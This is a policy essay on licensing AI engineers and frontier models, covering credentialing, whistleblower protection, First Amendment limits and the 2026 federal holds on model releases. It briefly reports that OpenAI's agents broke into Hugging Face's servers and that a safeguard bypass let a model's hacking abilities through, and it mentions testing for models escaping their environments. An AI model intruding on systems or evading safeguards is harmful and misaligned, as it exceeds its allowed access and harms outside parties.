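The United States has already tried to license people who write software. State boards license professional engineers (PEs) to protect the public from dangers such as collapsing bridges. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. Applicants there at first qualified by experience or took an exam in another branch of engineering. According to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), published by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the society, two bodies of the engineering association IEEE and the Texas board spent years promoting an exam specifically for software engineering. That exam became available in 2013.

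The US licensing exam for software engineers drew only 81 candidates in its first five sittings, according to NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams. The country had more than a million software developers. In April 2017, only 15 people took the exam for the first time, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 37 for agricultural and biological engineering. NCEES dropped the software exam after the April 2019 sitting.

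The council dropped its software engineering exam mainly because few people needed the license. Tim Miller, the council's director of exam services, told NSPE that it was hard to attract candidates if state boards were not regulating the profession. Most states also exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products, which includes nearly everybody at a software company. Candidates also had to pass a general engineering exam first, and Aaron Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, writes that many competent software engineers had backgrounds that did not prepare them for it. Collins thinks the remaining exam in computer engineering suits those who can pass the general one, since it covers security, quality assurance and much of the software in safety-critical machines.

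In May 1999 the council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers, calling it premature and saying it would not solve the problems of software quality and reliability. It preferred to support research and to work out what a software engineer ought to know. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired a later ACM task force on safety-critical software, doubted that the PE system was practical for software or would protect the public. Someone who writes payroll programs and someone who writes flight control software need different knowledge, and a single license could suggest that either was fit to do the other's job.

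The low take-up is weak evidence against a compulsory license, because people rarely take a hard exam they do not need. It does show that a voluntary license for AI engineers would probably fail, and that a compulsory one with the usual exemption for employees would exempt almost everyone at a frontier lab. The ACM's objection that licensing was premature is more serious. Software engineers have since agreed on a good deal of sound practice, such as how to test and review code. Researchers who train frontier models have much less to agree on, so it is fair to call a license for them premature today.

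### Proposals to credential AI practitioners

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma makes the most direct proposal, in an article excerpted in Security Boulevard's *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024). Engineers would need a license to build commercial AI products. They would work together on technical standards for particular fields and police their own profession, much as doctors and lawyers do. Sharma aims to influence engineering decisions before a product exists and to shift control over design from companies to engineers.

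The aim is good, since rules that apply at release come too late for some dangers. Doctors can judge a colleague's malpractice because they largely agree on what a competent doctor would have done. A board of AI engineers could discipline someone for faking a test result or ignoring a known security hole, but without similar agreement it would struggle to say whether a particular training method was negligent. A license for building commercial products might also not cover a model that a lab kept for its own research.

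Voluntary credentials already exist. The International Association of Privacy Professionals has offered an exam in AI governance since 2024, and in 2025 the professional body ISACA added a credential in auditing AI for people who already hold an auditing qualification. These exams can show that someone knows the relevant laws and methods, and an agency could accept them as part of a lab's training program. They do not test whether a person can recognize a model trying to escape its test environment.

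Once the EU's delayed rules for high-risk AI systems apply, organizations that use such systems will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but those people will not need a license. The employer will decide who qualifies, which is much cheaper than an exam. The authority requirement is useful because a well-trained supervisor who cannot switch off the system fails the fourth test in the table.

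### Whether a license would protect dissent

Some people want AI engineers to be licensed mainly so that the engineers can refuse an employer's unsafe order. A license might help little, as OpenAI showed around the start of October 2026 when it fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in.

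OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its policies on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to the incident or to METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not made its specific reasons public.

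The three former employees give a different account. Korbak says that OpenAI verbally cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR as the reason for the firing, and responds that talking to METR was the job. Wang says that the stated reason was access to an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang was given this access for recruiting, had asked IT staff to remove it, and reported an accidental click on a sensitive message within minutes. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The three also write that Balesni kept managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

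The public evidence does not settle who is right. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking to the press and say OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. They fear the firings will discourage others from raising concerns, and they ask the company to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. That request is reasonable whoever is right, since clear rules would also make real violations easier to prove.

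The three researchers would have kept a license like a pilot's after they lost their jobs, but one like a reactor operator's would have expired the day OpenAI fired them. The second kind would give employers more power over dissenters. Any license also creates a new way to punish people. A company could report a former employee to the licensing board for mishandling secrets, and that person could then lose a career as well as a job.

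A license can still help someone who refuses an order. Professional engineers generally have a duty to tell their employer, and other authorities where appropriate, when someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers the public. They can point out that they could lose their license for staying silent. But the company may be able to replace the engineer with a more agreeable license holder.

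In aviation and nuclear power, the main protection for workers who report dangers comes from employment law, which also covers people without licenses. A nuclear worker who is fired after reporting a danger can complain to the Department of Labor. If the worker shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the employer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the worker anyway. A similar rule for AI would have let a judge examine OpenAI's reasons for firing the researchers, and their answers, if they could first show that they had made a protected report.

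California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to deal with it. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR. A law that relies on outside evaluators should add that protection and have the agency write the rules on what employees may tell them. A lab could then still dismiss someone for misusing confidential information, but not for answering an evaluator's questions within those rules.

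## Testing a licensing law against legal limits and competition

Most companies that a licensing law would cover can afford excellent lawyers. A lab that failed to get a license would probably sue, and its customers might too. The law's supporters also have to answer the political objection that licenses mainly help the companies that already hold them.

### Where the power to license comes from

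Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the federal government owned all fissionable material in the country. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors if they had a license, but the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. In aviation, Congress declared in the Air Commerce Act of 1926 that the United States had complete sovereignty over its airspace, so a pilot needs permission to use something the government controls.

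AI has no obvious equivalent. Private companies own the chips, the data centers and the weights, and a model does not travel through public space. Broadcasting is not a close parallel either. Courts let the government impose more duties on broadcasters than on newspapers because radio frequencies are scarce, but anyone with the weights can copy a model.

Congress can, however, require licenses for things the government does not own. The NRC kept licensing reactors after companies bought their own fuel, and aviation and nuclear licensing now both rest largely on Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. Selling a model across the country is interstate commerce, and even a lab that keeps its model to itself buys chips and competes in a national market. A challenge to Congress's basic power to license AI would probably fail.

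Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to nuclear fuel. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) describes a system with up to three licenses. Microsoft would need one for a data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to deploy it. The data center license would be the easiest of the three to defend, because it is hard to argue that a data center is speech. But it would not control what happens to the model's weights after they leave the data center.

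### Whether a model license restricts speech

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens. The oldest kind is a requirement to get a license before publishing. AI licensing raises this problem only if releasing or using a model counts as speech.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them and discuss them with one another, but probably not weights, because people don't read trillions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. They think a model's output is probably protected as the user's speech, and that readers have a right to receive it, but that the model itself is unlikely to have rights.

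Their main precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who needed an export license to publish encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code, which programmers can read, was speech. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version that only a machine reads. The comparison is reasonable, but the ruling supports it only weakly, because the panel did not decide about object code and the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech, so Mark and Scher sensibly advise legislators to assume strong protection when drafting laws.

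If model weights were speech, the law would need the safeguards that the Supreme Court developed for film censorship in the 1960s: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The prompt decision and the burden on the government would be hard to reconcile with AI licensing. In 1968 the Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance partly because officials could take 50 to 57 days before going to court, and the review periods proposed for AI run from 45 to 90 days. The burden of proof is a harder problem, since the appeal of a license is that the applicant must show that the product is safe.

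A statute could divide the burden between the developer and the agency. The developer would have to supply a complete safety case and give the agency access for testing. The agency could then refuse a license only by making a written finding and defending it in court. If it found the evidence too weak to judge, it would have to identify what was missing. This would make refusing harder than it is for the FAA, but a court would probably overturn a refusal the agency couldn't explain anyway.

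The film rules matter much less if a court considers the law content-neutral, meaning that it does not depend on the message. Courts have upheld many restrictions on software because of what the software does. In 2001, for example, an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. Testing whether an agent can break into a server similarly looks like regulating conduct, but testing whether a chatbot will explain how to grow a pathogen looks more like regulating content.

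For a content-based rule, the government must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think a weapons rule could pass this test. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid legal training for two designated terrorist groups without proof that either was about to attack. They expect some judges to find loss of control too abstract to justify a similar restriction.

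Safety training can also change a model's political slant by accident, so a lab might claim that a compulsory test had censored its product. The statute should tie every test to a named danger and forbid the agency to consider political viewpoint. It should also exempt research papers. The government can block a publication on national security grounds only if it shows that publishing would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject.

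### Agency discretion and the refused applicant

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to use a power of great economic and political importance. Since 2024, they have stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Just Security's analysis of the June 2026 executive order argued that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute.

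A licensing law should state explicitly that the agency may refuse a model, and what finding would justify refusal. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) criticizes the Great American AI Act for omitting an important power, so that a developer could perhaps ignore its auditor's advice. The agency might try to close this gap by regulation, but Bullock notes that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read their powers so broadly.

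Congress cannot write all the technical detail, and Mark and Scher consider slow rulemaking one of the largest obstacles to approval schemes. Congress could let the agency issue its first rules immediately, take comments afterward and replace those rules by a fixed date. The statute would still have to list the dangers and set the test for refusing a license, so that the agency decides methods rather than policy.

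A refused applicant's rights depend heavily on whether the law says the agency "shall" or "may" license a model that meets the standard. "Shall", the wording used for aircraft, entitles a qualified developer to a license that the government can't deny without a fair procedure, while "may" gives the developer a much weaker claim. "Shall" is also safer because courts distrust open-ended discretion when speech is involved. Mark and Scher think due process poses little risk to an approval law, but they advise regulators to define what a lab is entitled to and when the entitlement begins.

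Federal law normally gives a refused applicant prompt notice, a brief statement of reasons and review by a court. Aviation and nuclear licensing add a hearing. A pilot whom the FAA turns down can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, and a company that the NRC turns down can demand a hearing at the NRC itself.

Classified evidence makes all of this harder, because a developer cannot answer a test result it is not allowed to see. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up several wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court set a useful precedent in 2014 when it held that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the order. An AI law should guarantee developers at least that, and let lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence.

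### The executive order and the June holds

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted frontier models from two companies, although Congress had passed no law for the purpose. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which the president signed on June 2, sets up a voluntary review only for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which of these are "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. According to the law firm King & Spalding, citing *Politico*, the administration had withdrawn a May draft with a 90-day review after David Sacks urged the president to reconsider.

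The order does not rule out mandatory licensing, though summaries often describe it that way. Section 3, on the voluntary review, includes a disclaimer that it does not authorize a license or preclearance requirement. That disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

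On June 12, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed an export license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Commerce cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

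The public evidence was a reported way to bypass the safeguards that limited the models' hacking abilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared foreign military intelligence could use the models, according to Reuters. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The head of Commerce's export control bureau later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

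OpenAI's case was less formal. Two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but said in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

| | Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
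|---|---|---|
| Government action | Export license requirement, June 12 | Request for a limited release, late June |
| Authority | Export control statute and regulations | A White House request |
| Stated reason | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | Security concerns |
| Access during the hold | None at first; selected partners could use Mythos 5 from June 26 | Partners cleared by the government |
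| End | Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30 | Public release on July 9 |

The legal basis for the Anthropic hold was weak. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights. Commerce could reply that rivals can use a model's answers to train their own models. However, the export rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The provision on military intelligence also applies only to particular countries, while the order covered foreigners everywhere.

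A customer of Anthropic sued on June 23. The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement a week later, so the case may never produce a ruling on whether access counts as an export. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Anthropic had less protection than an ordinary license applicant would have.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that a White House official denied giving OpenAI any clearance and said OpenAI did not need it. The official was right that the law did not require clearance. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported Altman saying that the company made "many changes" after talks with the administration. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing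 System* seems right that the program was voluntary in name only.

The administration finished its review framework in August and showed it to selected companies but did not publish it, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. The two June cases amply support ARI's complaint about unspecified criteria, but they are too few to show that the administration "regularly" prevented releases.

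The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries that officials could give one political party early access to a model, or delay a model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested, though it does not claim that either has happened. The conservative James Madison Institute opposes licensing itself, arguing that any power to block a release will become a political tool for whoever inherits it. It prefers voluntary testing before release. But the June holds took place under a voluntary system, so officials can hold up models even without a licensing law. A statute could at least make officials give reasons and defend them in court, though it would not stop a president from making threats in private.

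ARI's plan has a good rule for emergencies. A named senior official could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to go to court by June 15 to keep its hold on Anthropic, and show substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The Center for American Progress also suggests a congressional override. Because the Supreme Court struck down simpler legislative vetoes in 1983, the override would have to be a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

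### Whether licenses protect the largest labs

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, argues from experience against licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The FCC manages more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies. In Wheeler's experience, these licenses came to protect the businesses that held them more than the public. He says license holders turned their economic power into political power, then used it to weaken their public duties. Wheeler wants a new agency and binding standards for all AI, without what he calls a "golden ticket" for a few companies.

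Part of this argument does not apply to AI models. A frequency license has to exclude others because two stations on the same frequency interfere, but a model license need not exclude anyone. If the law provides that the agency "shall" approve every model that meets the standard, the tenth applicant has the same right to a license as the first. Wheeler's own example of good regulation is already close to licensing, since a talking Elmo toy had to meet FCC limits on radio emissions before it could be sold.

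A better objection is that applying for a license would burden small developers more than large ones. Suppose a review costs a developer $10 million in staff time and tests. That adds about 7% to the cost of a $140 million training run, but about 70% to the cost of a $14 million one. A startup that spends $5 million a month and has no other product would also lose another $10 million during a 60-day review, while a large lab could keep selling its previous model.

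Size thresholds spare most small companies, but a small company can still have a dangerous model. The government would do better to pay for some of the tests than to exempt the company. The FDA already waives its multimillion-dollar application fee for a small company's first drug. A fixed deadline for decisions would help small companies most, because they have the least money to operate on while they wait.

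Sacks made a broader accusation, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to a December 2026 Axios report. The term usually means that an agency has come to serve the industry it regulates, but critics also use it when companies shape rules to keep rivals out. Suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill and OpenAI wants the companies to help develop the tests they would take. But a company's interest in a rule does not make the rule wrong, and the plan's waiting period would slow Anthropic too.

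Secrecy is a clearer advantage for established companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the White House framework are the big ones, while the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Publishing the criteria would remove that advantage and do almost no harm, as long as test questions that only work if they are secret stay unpublished.

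None of these measures would prevent capture through expertise. Most people who understand frontier models work for a handful of labs, and the 737 MAX crashes showed what can happen when a regulator depends on a company's own engineers. Better pay, waiting periods before regulatory staff can take industry jobs, and published reasons for each decision would reduce the problem. ARI would also end the scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would force a public review but also give the industry a set date to lobby against renewal.

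### Open weights and foreign models

The White House review exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Officials told companies the same day that they were considering extending it to open models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued that early limits on open models would leave the market to a few companies with closed models.

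A licensing law should cover open models that have a listed dangerous ability and leave other open models alone. Exempting all open models would allow releases that nobody can reverse, and any lab that expected a refusal could publish its weights instead. The argument for an exemption still has force, because a company that gives its model away may have no revenue from it to pay for a review, and it cannot promise to monitor users or recall copies. At the frontier, the law would burden open developers more than closed ones, even with a subsidy. Congress should accept that harm to competition only for the gravest dangers.

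Foreign competition was the main argument against the June holds. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the holds could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. Sacks defended the president's earlier policy of winning a global race, writing that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

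Licensing foreign companies' products too, as aviation regulators do, would meet part of this objection. Airbus needs an FAA type certificate for a design before an American airline can carry passengers in it, so European and American manufacturers face the same test in the American market. Congress could similarly bar cloud providers and app stores from offering an unlicensed frontier model, wherever its developer was based. American labs would still have to follow the rules when selling abroad, where a Chinese competitor might not. A short deadline for licensing decisions would limit what the American labs lost.

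Weights that a foreign lab publishes are harder to control, because anyone can download them. Wheeler compares such models to pirate radio and recalls shutting down a station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The FCC could find that station by its signal, but a model running on a private computer does not broadcast one. A ban on downloading would also invite a First Amendment challenge. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it, because this burdened the addressee's right to receive it.

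If an American agency refuses to license a model and a Chinese lab publishes an equally dangerous one six months later, the refusal has delayed the danger by six months. The delay can be useful if software companies fix the flaws the model can find, or if vaccine makers prepare, but it has little value if nobody acts. No American statute can extend it without an agreement that includes China.
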